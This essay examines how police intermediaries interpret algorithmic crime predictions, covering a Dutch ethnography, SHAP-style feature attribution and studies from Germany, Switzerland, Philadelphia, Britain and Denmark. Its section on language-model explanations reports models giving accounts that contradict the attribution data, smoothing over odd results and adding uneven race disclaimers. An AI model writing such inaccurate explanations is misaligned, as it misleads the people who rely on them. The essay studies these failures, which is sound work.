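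Because the managers believed in the algorithm, they wanted to make its predictions more central. They invited the intelligence officers to their regular meetings and gave them about 20 minutes at the start to present their advice. The officers gained this position partly because of a success that the managers had credited to CAS, but after gaining it they began to do without CAS.

### Curators

Rick, the head of the intelligence department, encouraged the officers, telling them that their work was not only about CAS and that human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems". They had also noticed that they used many more sources than CAS did. Joey said he trusted what he could find in the police databases more than he trusted CAS, and that for public nuisance he no longer trusted CAS at all.

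The officers asked the local IT desk for a tool of their own. It ran on Excel and let them store police reports, label them and look for patterns. Louisa once spent much of a Sunday reading and labelling reports of car burglaries until she saw a connection between them. At the officers' request, the tool also calculated the likely hours of a crime from a weighted average of the periods in past reports, instead of using the CAS method they had objected to. The tool contained no learning algorithm, so the officers could check every result.

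The two systems' predictions often differed. In a sample week that Waardenburg recorded, CAS predicted home burglaries on Monday and Thursday between 12:00 and 16:00 and in the first four hours of Sunday. The Excel tool predicted them for one hour in the early afternoon on Tuesday, two hours on Thursday (11:00 to 12:00 and 17:00 to 18:00) and the first hour of Sunday. For car theft, CAS predicted midnight to 04:00 on six days, whereas the Excel tool predicted mainly daytime and evening hours, and only from Monday to Wednesday.

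The car thefts suggest that the officers did not fully understand how CAS handled time. An owner who parks in the evening and finds the car gone in the morning will report a period that begins in the evening. Using the start of that period would put the theft before midnight, but CAS put car thefts after midnight. The tool had its own weakness, since a figure for one hour on one weekday looks precise but may depend on a few reports.

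Officers who plan next week's patrols from last month's crimes are making a very simple forecast, although Waardenburg stresses that the Excel tool showed only past patterns and could not predict. This forecast is close to the benchmark that the evaluation of CAS had lacked, a plain record of recent crime. The station could now have compared both the CAS predictions and the Excel patterns with the burglaries that followed. Waardenburg describes no such comparison, and reports only that Louisa and her colleagues found their own times "more explainable".

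Wendy said at one point, "We don't refer to CAS anymore," but she also described officers still using it as a check. They would first see a problem themselves and then consult CAS, which would support their judgement. Such a check is useful only if a disagreement can change the advice, and nothing in her account suggests that it did.

The officers gradually shortened their presentations to the managers from a long document to a single slide. On it they put a problem and a recommendation, such as testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights at certain places, without giving a source. They stopped explaining their figures because the managers had looked at their phones during the explanations and then followed the advice anyway. Rick told his department that they "should keep these choices away from police management".

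As a result, only the intelligence officers knew what had happened. The managers still believed that CAS guided their work, and they sent a specialised team to one area for two weeks based on what was described in an email as the burglary "predictions". The data scientists also misunderstood the situation. They thought the officers were making the predictions meaningful to the police, so they had no reason to ask what was wrong with the predictions.

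### Why did they stop using the predictions?

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg et al.) attributes the outcome to the officers being able to cross the boundary with the managers but not the one with machine learning. At first they were strangers to both the managers and the data scientists. By asking questions and reading reports, they eventually learned what a manager could use, but nobody could tell them how the algorithm had reached a prediction. They had become good at giving advice but still could not say what a prediction meant, so they gave advice without it.

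In terms of translation theory, the officers got better at translating to the police but made no progress in translating from the algorithm. As messengers, they extracted the predictions and passed them on. As interpreters, they examined the predictions and "domesticated" them, or fitted them to police work, but by the time they became curators they had stopped translating.

This explains much of what happened, including why the officers asked for reasons first and gave up on CAS later. It does not explain their response to the burglary times. The officers had worked out the rule behind those times, or believed they had, and rejected it because they thought it was wrong. A full explanation from the data scientists would only have confirmed their view. The officers needed somebody willing to correct the calculation or show them evidence that it worked, so in this case the data scientists'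 refusal explains more than opacity does.

The boundary with machine learning may not have been impassable either. Waardenburg calls the algorithm relatively basic, and the 2018 paper says that the officers were slowly learning to "unpack" its features. Her thesis also describes a large European bank whose developers built what they called a translation machine. For each transaction that the bank's algorithm flagged as suspicious, it listed the top three indicators, such as unusually large cash withdrawals, and experienced analysts used the list to explain the alerts to their colleagues. Wendy had asked for almost exactly this. The account is too short to show whether the bank's analysts ever replaced an alert with their own judgement.

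Such cooperation was difficult at the police, where the two groups rarely met. Waardenburg recognises that the hierarchy and separate departments hindered contact, and suggests studying places where developers and users work more closely together. Intelligence officers at the national gatherings also came to favour replacing predictions, but they all had the same algorithm and the same distant developers, so comparing them cannot show how much the separation mattered.

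The intelligence officers may not have replaced the predictions to raise their status, but the status they gained gave them little reason to stop or to admit it. They had been back-office staff whom nobody asked for an opinion, and now they had "a seat at the table", as Wendy put it. However, their standing rose while they were still interpreting CAS, and it would have been safer to keep doing that. If they had wanted recognition, they would probably also have told managers that the ideas were their own. But their advice probably carried more weight if people thought it came from CAS, because patrol officers trusted the algorithm more than their own colleagues.

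The managers' preference for brevity also explains why the officers could drop CAS without anyone noticing, though not why they lost faith in it. If a manager had asked even once to see the red square behind a recommendation, he or she would have quickly discovered the change.

These explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly true. When their questions went unanswered, the officers checked the databases and found what looked like mistakes. They lost confidence in CAS when the data scientists dismissed these concerns. Opacity started this process, but better communication might have stopped it at several points.

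### Proposed remedies

Waardenburg wants developers and users to work together from the design stage onwards, rather than leave the translation to one dedicated group. Developers would have to learn how users do their work, and users would need enough statistics to see the limits of a prediction. At a consumer goods company described in her thesis, the brokers reported back to the developers of a recruitment system, who added a chart that made the results easier to use. The Dutch officers also tried to give feedback, but nobody was obliged to act on it.

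She also proposes regulating and closely monitoring the brokers, so that they don't go from translating predictions to replacing them. Access to data complicates this, because brokers need it to put a prediction in context, but unrestricted access to the police databases also led the officers to trust their own conclusions more. She thinks users have a duty to ask whether what they are looking at could have come from the algorithm at all.

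A ban on substitution would make sense if the predictions were better than the officers' judgement, but the study was not designed to test that. If CAS did place burglaries at the wrong time of day, strict monitoring would have made the officers send patrols out in the morning for nothing. A written record would have been more useful, showing which predictions the officers had dropped, what they had added and where the additions came from. The managers would have known whose advice they were taking, and after a year somebody could have checked which source had been more accurate.

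Such a record would also help with another of Waardenburg's proposals, that auditors examine how people use a system as well as the system itself. In this case the suspects' names were in the slides, so an audit of the code would have missed them.

She cautions that her findings may not apply in other fields, because police culture values short, practical instructions, while users elsewhere may insist on evidence, as radiologists do. She expects more advanced and more opaque algorithms to affect brokers' work even more. That is plausible if opacity was the main reason intelligence officers came to replace the predictions. But if the main reason was how developers handled corrections, an advanced system with responsive developers might do better than CAS did.

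*Screen-level bureaucrats in the age of algorithms* (Soares, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2024) reports another ethnographic study of the Dutch police, this one of employees whose work is supported by algorithms. The last version of CAS relied on just two simple counts, so it offered a natural test of the opacity explanation. If officers had abandoned the predictions because they could not see the reasons for them, they should have returned to them at that point, whereas if they had lost trust in CAS for other reasons, they would have stayed with their own tools. CAS is now out of use, so researchers would have to reconstruct what officers did from interviews and old slides.

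## Can the reasons for a prediction be shown to the broker?

Waardenburg calls the boundary between the intelligence officers and the algorithm "insurmountable". The police data scientists similarly claimed that their method required "such complex mathematical reasoning that it probably extends beyond human reasoning". These claims are hard to accept for CAS, because a logistic regression score is a weighted sum that anyone with the weights can break down into its terms.

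### Taking a red square apart

Logistic regression gives each square a probability *p* through this formula:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{47}x_{47}$$

The *x*'s are the square's values for the 47 variables, such as the number of burglaries in the past two weeks. The *b*'s are weights fitted to past data, and *b*₀ is a constant. The left-hand side is the log-odds, another way of writing the probability. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, rarer events have negative log-odds, and adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds.

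Feature attribution calculates how much each variable raised or lowered a particular prediction. The simplest form multiplies the variable's weight by the difference between its value for the square and its value for a typical square. The table shows this calculation for two squares and three variables. All its numbers, including the weights, are invented.

| Variable | Weight | Typical square | Square A | Contribution in A | Square B | Contribution in B |
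|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries in the past two weeks | 0.8 | 0 | 3 | +2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Addresses | 0.01 | 100 | 110 | +0.1 | 250 | +1.5 |
| Average house price (thousands of euros) | 0.005 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 450 | +1.0 |
| Total | | | | +2.5 | | +2.5 |

With a constant of −6.75, the typical square has log-odds of −4.5, or a probability of about 1 percent. Squares A and B are both 2.5 higher, at −2.0, or a probability of about 12 percent, so the map would show them in the same shade of red. But A is red almost entirely because of recent burglaries, and B because it has many addresses and expensive houses.

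Fred, one of the intelligence officers, wanted to know this difference so that he could choose between patrols, which suit square A, and advice to residents about their locks, which suits square B. He wanted to see only whether a prediction came mainly from police data or demographic data, not all 47 contributions. Two numbers per square are enough for this, the sum for the 28 crime variables and the sum for the 19 population variables. In the example, they are 2.4 and 0.1 for square A, and 0 and 2.5 for square B.

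Dennis, the lead developer, argued that there were too many possible variations for people to work through with common sense. He was right about finding the weights, which does take a computer. But once the computer has found them, applying them to one square takes 47 multiplications. The station's weekly list had about 56 locations, so a short program could have calculated all 2,632 contributions in less than a second and printed the three largest for each location. The officers asked for something like this and did not get it, but the mathematics was not what stood in the way. (If CAS also contained a neural network, as the official evaluation suggests, the calculation would have been harder, though still possible.)

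### What the list would not have told the officers

The contributions are less reliable than they look, because many of the variables overlap. CAS used both the number of burglaries in the past two weeks and the time since the last one, which carry much of the same information. If two variables were always equal, weights of 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 1.4 and −0.6 would all produce the same map, because only their sum matters. With the last pair, an officer would see one count of burglaries raising the risk and an identical count lowering it.

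Real variables are never identical, so the program does settle on particular weights, but small chance variations in the data can determine which ones. Fred's two totals would have been more reliable, because errors within a group largely cancel out. They still would not have been completely reliable, because squares with many addresses also tend to have more burglaries, so the two groups are correlated.

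CAS also rebuilt its model every week. An officer might tell a manager that a square was red mainly because of recent burglaries, and a week later find a different main reason although nothing in the square had changed. Most of the three years of data stayed the same from week to week, so probably only the weights of overlapping variables would have changed much. The data scientists could also have kept the weights fixed for a few months.

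A more serious limitation is that a contribution to a score does not show what causes crime, and the Police Academy's evaluators had asked the officers to find causes. In square B, house prices add 1.0 to the log-odds. Burglars may look for expensive houses, or the owners may be away more often, or they may be more likely to report a burglary to the police. Advice about locks makes sense in the first case and a timer for the lights in the second. In the third, there may be no extra risk.

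The list also doesn't show how the data were prepared. It would not have revealed the rule for burglary times that the officers complained about, because the data scientists applied that rule at that stage, before the program calculated any weights.

In most weeks, the list would probably have been dull, naming recent burglaries that the officers could look up themselves. It would have been more interesting for squares like B, which the officers used to delete, because they would at least have seen what contributed to the prediction before deleting it.

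### Shapley values for models that are not sums

It is easy to see how much each variable adds to a weighted sum, because its effect is the same whatever the other variables are. In many newer models, a variable's effect depends on the others. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) describes XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, as widely adopted in financial risk modelling. In such a model, a recent burglary might add a lot to the predicted risk of a crowded street and almost nothing to that of a quiet one, so no single weight describes its effect.

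The usual solution comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who depend on each other. SHAP, a method Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, treats the variables as the players and the prediction as the winnings. It adds the variables one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order.

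Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that a model gives a square a risk of 2 percent if it has neither recent burglaries nor many addresses, 6 percent with only the burglaries, 4 percent with only the addresses, and 16 percent with both. If we count the burglaries first, they add 4 percentage points and the addresses then add 10. If we count the addresses first, they add 2 and the burglaries then add 12. Averaged over the two orders, the burglaries contribute 8 points and the addresses 6, which add up to the 14-point difference between 2 and 16 percent.

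Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, give the general formula for the contribution of variable *i*, here in slightly simpler notation:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

*F* is the full set of variables, *S* is any group of them without *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's prediction from the variables in *S* alone. The part in square brackets is what *i* adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly that group comes before *i*. There are more than 10⁵⁹ ways to order 47 variables, so programs rely on sampling or shortcuts. TreeSHAP, a version for models made of decision trees, finds the exact answer quickly. For the log-odds of a logistic regression, the method can give the same contributions as the table above if the typical square has the average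 value of every variable.

One weakness of the method is that its explanations can depend partly on the model's predictions for impossible cases. A model usually cannot make a prediction with half its variables missing, so the program fills the gaps with values from a background sample of other cases. If the variables are correlated, this creates squares that could not exist, such as one with 250 addresses and no inhabitants.

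The background sample also goes out of date. John points out that SHAP may misrepresent what drives the predictions if the population changes but the sample does not, and that a borrower could get a different explanation for the same outcome six months later. In tests on loans from 2015 to 2024, John found that regularly updating the sample made the explanations more stable over time.

Averaging hides the effects of combinations. In the example, 8 of the 14 points appear only when a square has both recent burglaries and many addresses, but an officer who sees "8 and 6" cannot tell. John also cites research showing that small changes in the data can cause large changes in an explanation, and that people can manipulate SHAP so that it misrepresents a model. Manipulation is a bigger worry for a police force that buys a system than for one that builds its own, as the Dutch did. Like the simpler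 contributions, a Shapley value describes the model and does not show what causes the crime.

### A test with retired police officers

Even if the reasons are available, they may not improve decisions. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues tested this in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people without police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a hotspot to patrol. An AI assistant then recommended a hotspot, and they made their final choice. They had three minutes per round, and won ten points for a correct choice or lost ten for a wrong one.

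One group received no explanation, and the others received a written explanation, a visual one or both. The explanations gave the percentage each factor contributed, a confidence score and a similar past case. The researchers wanted to know whether people would follow the assistant when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong, which they call appropriate trust.

No type of explanation improved appropriate trust on any of the researchers' measures. On average, the retired officers chose correctly in about four of the eight rounds and the others in about three. Officers who received both text and visuals trusted the assistant more, with an average rating of 61 on a scale from −100 to +100, against 41 for the other officers. But there were only 12 officers, about three in each of the four groups, so this difference may well be due to chance.

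The test also put explanations at a disadvantage. The assistant was fictional, and the researchers decided in advance when it would be right. They gave it good location data in four rounds and poor data in the other four, and made it right in two of each. Checking the quality of its data therefore could not help a participant decide whether to follow it. A real model's explanations might contain better clues, although nobody can assume that they do.

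The comments indicate how people use explanations under time pressure. Half the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation. Twelve participants without police experience wrote that they went along with the assistant when an explanation was hard to follow, because checking it was too much work. A broker has days to look into a prediction and can search the police databases, so the results are more relevant to the managers and patrol officers who receive the advice than to the broker.

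### Letting a language model write the explanation

A SHAP value of +0.135 means little to most police managers or loan applicants. Researchers have therefore started to use language models to turn such numbers into ordinary prose. Much of this work uses credit data, partly because lenders often have a legal duty to give reasons for a refusal. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe how it works:

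1. A predictive model scores a case, such as a loan application.
2. SHAP calculates the contribution of each variable, and a program selects the three largest.
3. The program puts these into a prompt, together with an explanation of SHAP, the applicant's details, the corresponding averages for accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the threshold for refusal.
4. A language model writes an explanation of up to 250 words.

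In one example, an applicant wanted to repay a loan over 48 months, whereas approved applicants took about 18 months on average. The language model correctly presented this difference as the most important reason for the refusal.

The language model has no access to the predictive model's workings, so it has to supply a story connecting the few numbers it receives. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), which proposes a system for adapting such texts to different readers, warns that fluent explanations may depart from the evidence and present attribution as causation. For square B, a language model could easily write that burglars are drawn to expensive houses, though nobody has checked this. Dennis's story about addicts and bad locks was the same kind of guess.

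Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether the texts at least agreed with the SHAP values. They had five language models explain 400 unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees, students and law school applicants. For the three most important variables, they checked whether the text gave the right value, direction (raising or lowering the risk) and order of importance.

| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct order |
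|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Most errors of direction were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. In data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Because more women than men had one to five years of experience, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important variable right for 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men.

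The two most expensive models showed no such differences in accuracy between groups, and stronger models than any of these five were already available when the paper appeared in November 2026, so mistakes of this kind will probably become rare. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the race of rejected law school applicants, its explanations for 38 percent of the non-white applicants stated that race and gender had played no role, compared with only 12 percent for the white ones. These disclaimers used up part of the 250 words, so non-white applicants received less actual explanation.

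A second program can catch many of the errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tests this on 100 texts, chosen as the worst of four batches. About 30 of them contained at least one mistake. A language model extracted the claims from each text, a simple rule compared them with the SHAP table, and the language model rewrote the text if anything was wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this reduced the number of faulty texts to three. With an added step to make the writing flow better, more than 20 faulty texts remained, partly because smoothing the writing sometimes made it depart from the numbers.

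He and Martens also found that language models tend to "correct" results that go against common sense. In one case, a lack of family support raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model wrote that it lowered the chance. This is a problem for brokers because an odd result is often the first sign that something is wrong with the data or the model. If overlapping variables in a system like CAS made recent burglaries appear to lower the risk, an officer looking at the table would notice, but a language model might hide the problem by writing that they raised the risk.

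*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that a credit-risk system built in the recommended way failed even a minimal check of this kind. It also notes that readers prefer prose to tables, so a wrong text does more harm than a wrong table.

### Does the text help its readers?

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts that explained the output of predictive models, including SHAP charts, once with and once without an accompanying text by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale and their trust in the prediction 0.26 points higher. The ratings rose most among people with the least experience of such charts.

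However, these ratings measure whether people felt they understood the model. The researchers did not test whether people actually understood it or made better decisions. The texts were also partly promotional, because the researchers prompted the language model to close with how the system helps its users and mention any improvements in accuracy. For example, the text about a heatmap for inspecting circuit boards included the finding that inspectors who used such maps had found 93 percent of defects instead of 82 percent. That improvement is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain anything about the board in the picture.

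Lukassen and colleagues did test decisions, using forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, but their readers were language models standing in for people. The explanations produced no detectable gain in accuracy on any of five tasks. When the readers had to estimate how far off a forecast was, the right explanation raised their confidence from 3.81 without any text to 3.95 on a five-point scale. An explanation written for a different week raised it almost as much, to 3.90.

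The most worrying result came when the researchers fed the forecasting model false figures for past electricity use. The readers recognised 30 percent of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without the text, but only 15 percent with it. The text accurately described how the model had used the false figures, and this made the forecast look sensible.

The experiment may underestimate what a person would gain from the prose, because these readers also had the SHAP values, which a language model can read without help. It still suggests a danger for brokers, whose job includes noticing when the data are wrong. *Show Me How* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helped people understand what they would have to change to get a different prediction, suggests that training would help. Novices seemed inclined to rely on the chatbot too much, while participants who knew about the weaknesses of language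 models were more careful, though the study did not measure over-reliance directly.

### What this leaves for the broker

In terms of translation theory, feature attribution does much of the "translating from", the half of the job where the Dutch officers got stuck. For a simple model like theirs, a computer can show which variables made a square red. For more complicated models, SHAP gives a rougher answer. The other half is restating the result in words a manager understands, and a language model can draft that too.

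The drafts leave out whatever is missing from the data. The evaluators set the officers three tasks: actualising, interpreting and explaining. Actualising depends on news such as Monday's arrest of a burglar. Interpreting depends on police reports and on what neighbourhood officers know. If a police force gave a language model access to the reports, the model might do in minutes the reading and labelling that took Louisa much of a Sunday, but none of these experiments tested that. Explaining, which for the evaluators means finding out why a place has a high risk, still requires somebody to visit square B and look at the locks. Somebody also has to decide whether a prediction deserves a patrol, and to tell the manager when the advice no longer comes from the system.

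The table of contributions is probably more useful to the broker than the prose. An intelligence officer can learn to read the top three contributions in an afternoon, and the table keeps oddities visible. Fluent prose would be easier for the police managers to read, but they had shown little interest in explanations.

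## Crime analysts and prediction operators in other police forces

Unlike the Dutch intelligence officers, the police employees who checked computer predictions in Germany and Switzerland had a screen that showed why the software had raised an alert. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021) describes how these employees, known as operators, worked, drawing on three years of interviews and observation in the two countries, up to about 2020.

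On a Monday morning in the summer of 2016, an officer in a Swiss police station loaded the weekend's burglaries into PRECOBS, a program that estimated where burglars would strike next. He checked every alert against the underlying records. One break-in looked like the result of relationship trouble, so he dismissed that alert. He wrote a short memo with a map for each remaining alert and sent it to the planning staff.

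PRECOBS relies on a pattern that criminologists call near repeats, in which a professional who has burgled one home often returns to the neighbourhood within days. The program checks each new burglary for triggers, which suggest professional work, and anti-triggers, which suggest that nobody will come back. An alert covers the area around the burglary and lasts five to seven days. The operator's screen marks triggers in blue, anti-triggers in magenta and missing information in yellow.

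PRECOBS therefore issues each alert because of a particular burglary, which the operator can look up. Fred, the Dutch officer who had to guess whether a square was red because of recent crime or its population, would not have had that problem with PRECOBS.

### What the operators could change

The operators mostly looked for facts that the program did not have. One of them explained that a break-in at a flat left empty for four weeks might be somebody looking for a place to sleep. If only a PlayStation was missing, a quarrel between ex-partners or a drug problem was more likely than a professional burglar. Thieves who took bicycles from a basement had technically burgled a home, but they were not the burglars the police were after.

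Some departments accepted about half of the alerts, and others up to 80 percent. These rates do not show whether the operators were right. Finding out would require counting the burglaries that followed the alerts they rejected.

Senior officers told the operators that they were free to reject alerts, but several operators thought it safer to accept a doubtful alert than to explain later why they had rejected one that came true. The Dutch officers had at first listed every prediction for much the same reason. The official instructions for PRECOBS added to the pressure by allowing operators to reject an alert only if they knew something that clearly contradicted the program, such as an arrest that was not yet in the database.

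Operators often had trouble putting their doubts into words, and some spoke of a "gut feeling". One department therefore required them to explain each decision to a colleague before they accepted or rejected an alert. Another gave them a checklist, with questions such as whether a witness had seen the burglar. At the Dutch station, nobody asked the intelligence officers to give such reasons.

Operators could also get too many alerts. One recalled having twenty active at once, which can happen without a surge in crime, since three new alerts a day, each lasting a week, add up to 21. The patrols could not cover them all, and the operator had no criteria for choosing, so he picked some more or less at random. When they got too many alerts, a few experienced operators changed the program's settings so that it raised fewer. This kept the workload manageable, but the number of alerts then partly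 reflected how many patrol cars were free.

### From the memo to the patrol car

The operator also decided what the map looked like. By default, PRECOBS drew a circle with a radius of 400 metres around the burglary, and operators often replaced it with an area bounded by main roads or railway tracks. The program could also colour the surrounding tiles according to past burglaries. Some departments removed the colours because patrol officers went almost exclusively to the red tiles and neglected the yellow and green ones. A careless map could damage the operator's credibility with patrol officers, who joked that they now had to police fish when one map included a stretch of river.

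The memo gave the details of the burglary and often recommended measures, such as plainclothes patrols at dusk. Planning staff decided whether they had enough people, and local supervisors presented the result at the briefing before a shift. By then most departments had cut the memo down to a map, the dates and a few notes. Patrol officers liked this because they could see at a glance where to drive.

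Egbert and Leese object that each simplification makes the prediction look more certain. The operator knows that a further burglary is only somewhat more likely than usual, but the patrol officer gets a map that seems to show where one will happen. The handout leaves out how confident the operator was and how many other alerts the operator dropped. This hardly matters if officers only drive down a street a few extra times, but it matters more if they stop people there, because they may treat an ordinary passer-by as a suspect.

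A system like this also depends on who does the checking. PRECOBS operators usually came from existing staff and took a two-day course. For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. A developer on a national crime-mapping project told him that when the maps spread to new districts, the person who checked them was sometimes "not quite qualified enough". Veale does not name the country, but the project closely resembles the Dutch one, in which intelligence officers also add context to the maps, and may be the same project.

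### American analysts who knew the data

Arvind Karunakaran studied crime analysts who, like the Dutch officers, started out with low status. The analysts gained authority by cleaning and joining the data behind the predictions, whereas the Dutch officers gained it by giving advice that managers found useful. Kellogg and colleagues mention the analysts' case in their review.

Someone who prepares the data learns things that a list of variables doesn't show. The Dutch officers had to work out from old reports how CAS apparently timed burglaries, which an analyst who had prepared those records would have known. Veale describes a regional police department that tried to predict human trafficking. Its model pointed almost entirely to car washes, because the police had received a tip about them and had started looking there. The modeller knew this history and could discount the result, but found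 it hard to explain to superiors.

### Philadelphia: predictions without a broker

Patrol officers in Philadelphia received predictions with nobody to interpret them. In an experiment from June 2015 to January 2016, a program called HunchLab chose three squares, each 500 feet (about 150 metres) across, in each police district for every eight-hour shift. Officers at the district station printed the maps themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups of five. The first group patrolled as usual, and the second told its officers about the squares at roll call. The third did the same and also assigned a marked car to the squares, while the fourth assigned an unmarked car.

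*Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, 2019) analyses notes from about 100 shifts on which researchers rode along in these cars. Many officers rejected the whole idea of predicting crime by computer, while others had specific complaints. Two officers said that much the same squares came up night after night although nothing happened there, and that the program did not move one square after a killing a block or so outside it, even though shootings often lead to retaliation nearby. Another officer complained that a square had appeared only after a robbery, when it was too late.

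In some of these complaints, officers expected too much of a prediction. Three squares cover about seven hectares, so most of a district's crimes will happen elsewhere even if the squares are well chosen. A square may also have a quiet week because the patrol scared offenders off. A broker could have explained this to the officers, and could have moved a square after the killing. But even a broker could not always have told them why a square was chosen, because the developers had added a little randomness to stop the same squares from coming up every day.

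One supervisor invited the researchers to look at the district's own crime maps "to see where crime really happens", though those maps used the same crime data as HunchLab. Officers accepted the data as a record of past crime but not as a forecast. The Dutch officers similarly preferred their Excel tool to CAS.

Not everyone was hostile. One officer with years of experience in her district was glad that the squares took her down streets she had never patrolled. The experiment had some positive results, but only when marked cars patrolled the squares for property crime. This suggests that a prediction can be useful without a broker if a department sets aside a car for it. Most of the German and Swiss departments had a broker but no spare cars. Setting cars aside also made some officers in Philadelphia furious, because they had to stay near their squares while colleagues dealt with one emergency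 call after another.

### British officers and the plan to send predictions to their phones

One British chief inspector wanted software to direct patrol officers without anybody in between. In a 2017 interview, he described an app that would alert officers when they came near a hotspot and give them a task, such as patrolling the area on foot for 20 minutes. He called this the "uberization of policing". Because he expected officers to resist, he also wanted to award them points for following the instructions and to publish the scores.

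Sandhu and Fussey (2020), in *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, interviewed him and 39 other people in four British police organisations in 2017 and 2019. Many of the officers were sceptical. Some said they would switch the software off, or leave it on and rarely do what it suggested. (These were statements of intent, and the researchers did not report on actual patrols.)

One of the officers' two main objections was that the software predicted things they already knew, such as shoplifting in shopping centres. This is a fair complaint about a costly system, although a hotspot can seem obvious after someone points it out. Having officers name next week's hotspots before they see the map would better test whether they already knew them.

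Their other objection was that the police themselves produce much of the data. If officers disproportionately stop young black men, a program that learns from the stops will send them back to young black men. One officer said of repeated patrols that "hotspots get hotter". These officers understood the software's weaknesses without needing anyone to explain it, and this made them trust it less. Kent Police tried PredPol, an American program whose inputs are easy to understand because it uses only the type, place and time of past crimes, but did not renew the licence.

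None of the interviewees described a distinct broker. One head of a digital policing unit planned instead to train officers to assess the hotspots critically and let them make the final decision. An officer who ignores a hotspot then knows exactly how the plan was changed, but the software's developers and the commanders may not.

### An English force where officers check the scores themselves

In *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) studied a different kind of prediction, one about people. In 2018 he interviewed seven officers and staff in a mid-sized English police force. Since 2016 the force had given every suspect and convicted offender in its database a risk score. The interviewees were among the most active users of the system, so they probably liked it more than their colleagues did.

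The program multiplies two numbers. The first is the risk of reoffending, which a decision tree calculates from how often, how recently and for what kinds of crime a person has come to the attention of the police in the past two years. The second is a harm score, the sum of fixed values for every offence in the person's criminal career. Murder counts for 100 and burglary for 40. Somebody with three burglaries therefore has a higher harm score (120) than somebody with one murder (100), and may well have a higher risk of reoffending too.

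Officers could see both numbers, a third one for how recent the harm was, and a spreadsheet that explained the calculation. Even so, the interviewees knew only roughly how it worked. They relied instead on the case files, which they could open from the same screen. One woman appeared on the most-wanted list because the police had arrested her, along with more than 20 others, in a murder inquiry. She was never charged. Under the developers' rule, only convictions and cases awaiting a court decision should have counted. A chief inspector read the file and had her taken off the list.

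The files could also show that a high score deserved attention. When a neighbour reported that a boy had threatened his brother, the officers who attended saw little cause for alarm. A colleague noticed the high score, looked up the history and found that the boy might really stab his brother. The police then took stronger measures to protect the family.

These officers used the scores directly, without a separate broker. They filtered the list by area or type of offence, checked the names at the top and decided what to do, so they knew what they had changed. At meetings about resources, they had to justify ignoring a high score. The chief inspector feared that after a tragedy somebody would point to the score and ask, "Why didn't you do it?" This fear made the scores hard to ignore, but it also led officers to state their disagreements with the system openly.

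The chief inspector chose by instinct whom to deal with first, as the scores alone did not determine this. He or she had the capacity for perhaps one or two people from the top of the list. Helping one of them could take three to six months, and there would be new names by the next meeting. By contrast, an ethics committee at a police department in Veale's study had told staff to work down such lists in order, though professional judgement could override the order.

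### Denmark: forecasts by hand on an expensive platform

The Danish police expected far more from POL-INTEL, a platform from the American company Palantir for searching and analysing many databases together. Before parliament approved its use in 2017, they called it a "super weapon" that could predict crime. Karlsson's (2024) doctoral thesis, *The Digital Leviathan*, examines what became of this promise, using official documents, observation and interviews, most of them from 2021 and 2022.

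In March 2018, a police director announced that the police had abandoned the predictive function because Denmark had too little crime for it. This is plausible, since learning algorithms need many examples, but the police had not mentioned the problem while they were asking for the platform. An internal evaluation in November 2019 found that several of the expected benefits had not appeared. It attributed this partly to users, who had to make a large mental adjustment, and to an organisation that was still changing. There were technical problems too. When Karlsson finished the thesis, the police had still not connected the systems for telephone data and number-plate cameras.

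In 2021 the police told parliament that they did not use POL-INTEL to predict crime patterns, but their analysts still made forecasts. To plan patrols for Easter 2022, one analyst looked at where burglaries had happened at Easter in 2017, 2018 and 2019, leaving out the pandemic years because so many people had stayed at home. The analyst then put the areas on a few slides for the patrol briefing. Karlsson considers this a kind of predictive policing under another name. The analyst made this forecast and so can fully explain the reasons for it.

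The analysts could not see everything, however. Palantir decides how the platform structures the data, and for this reason one senior analyst's unit had largely turned to open-source tools. The data also needed a lot of interpretation. A digger stolen from a building site could appear under three crime codes, so an analyst looking for similar thefts might have to read 500 reports.

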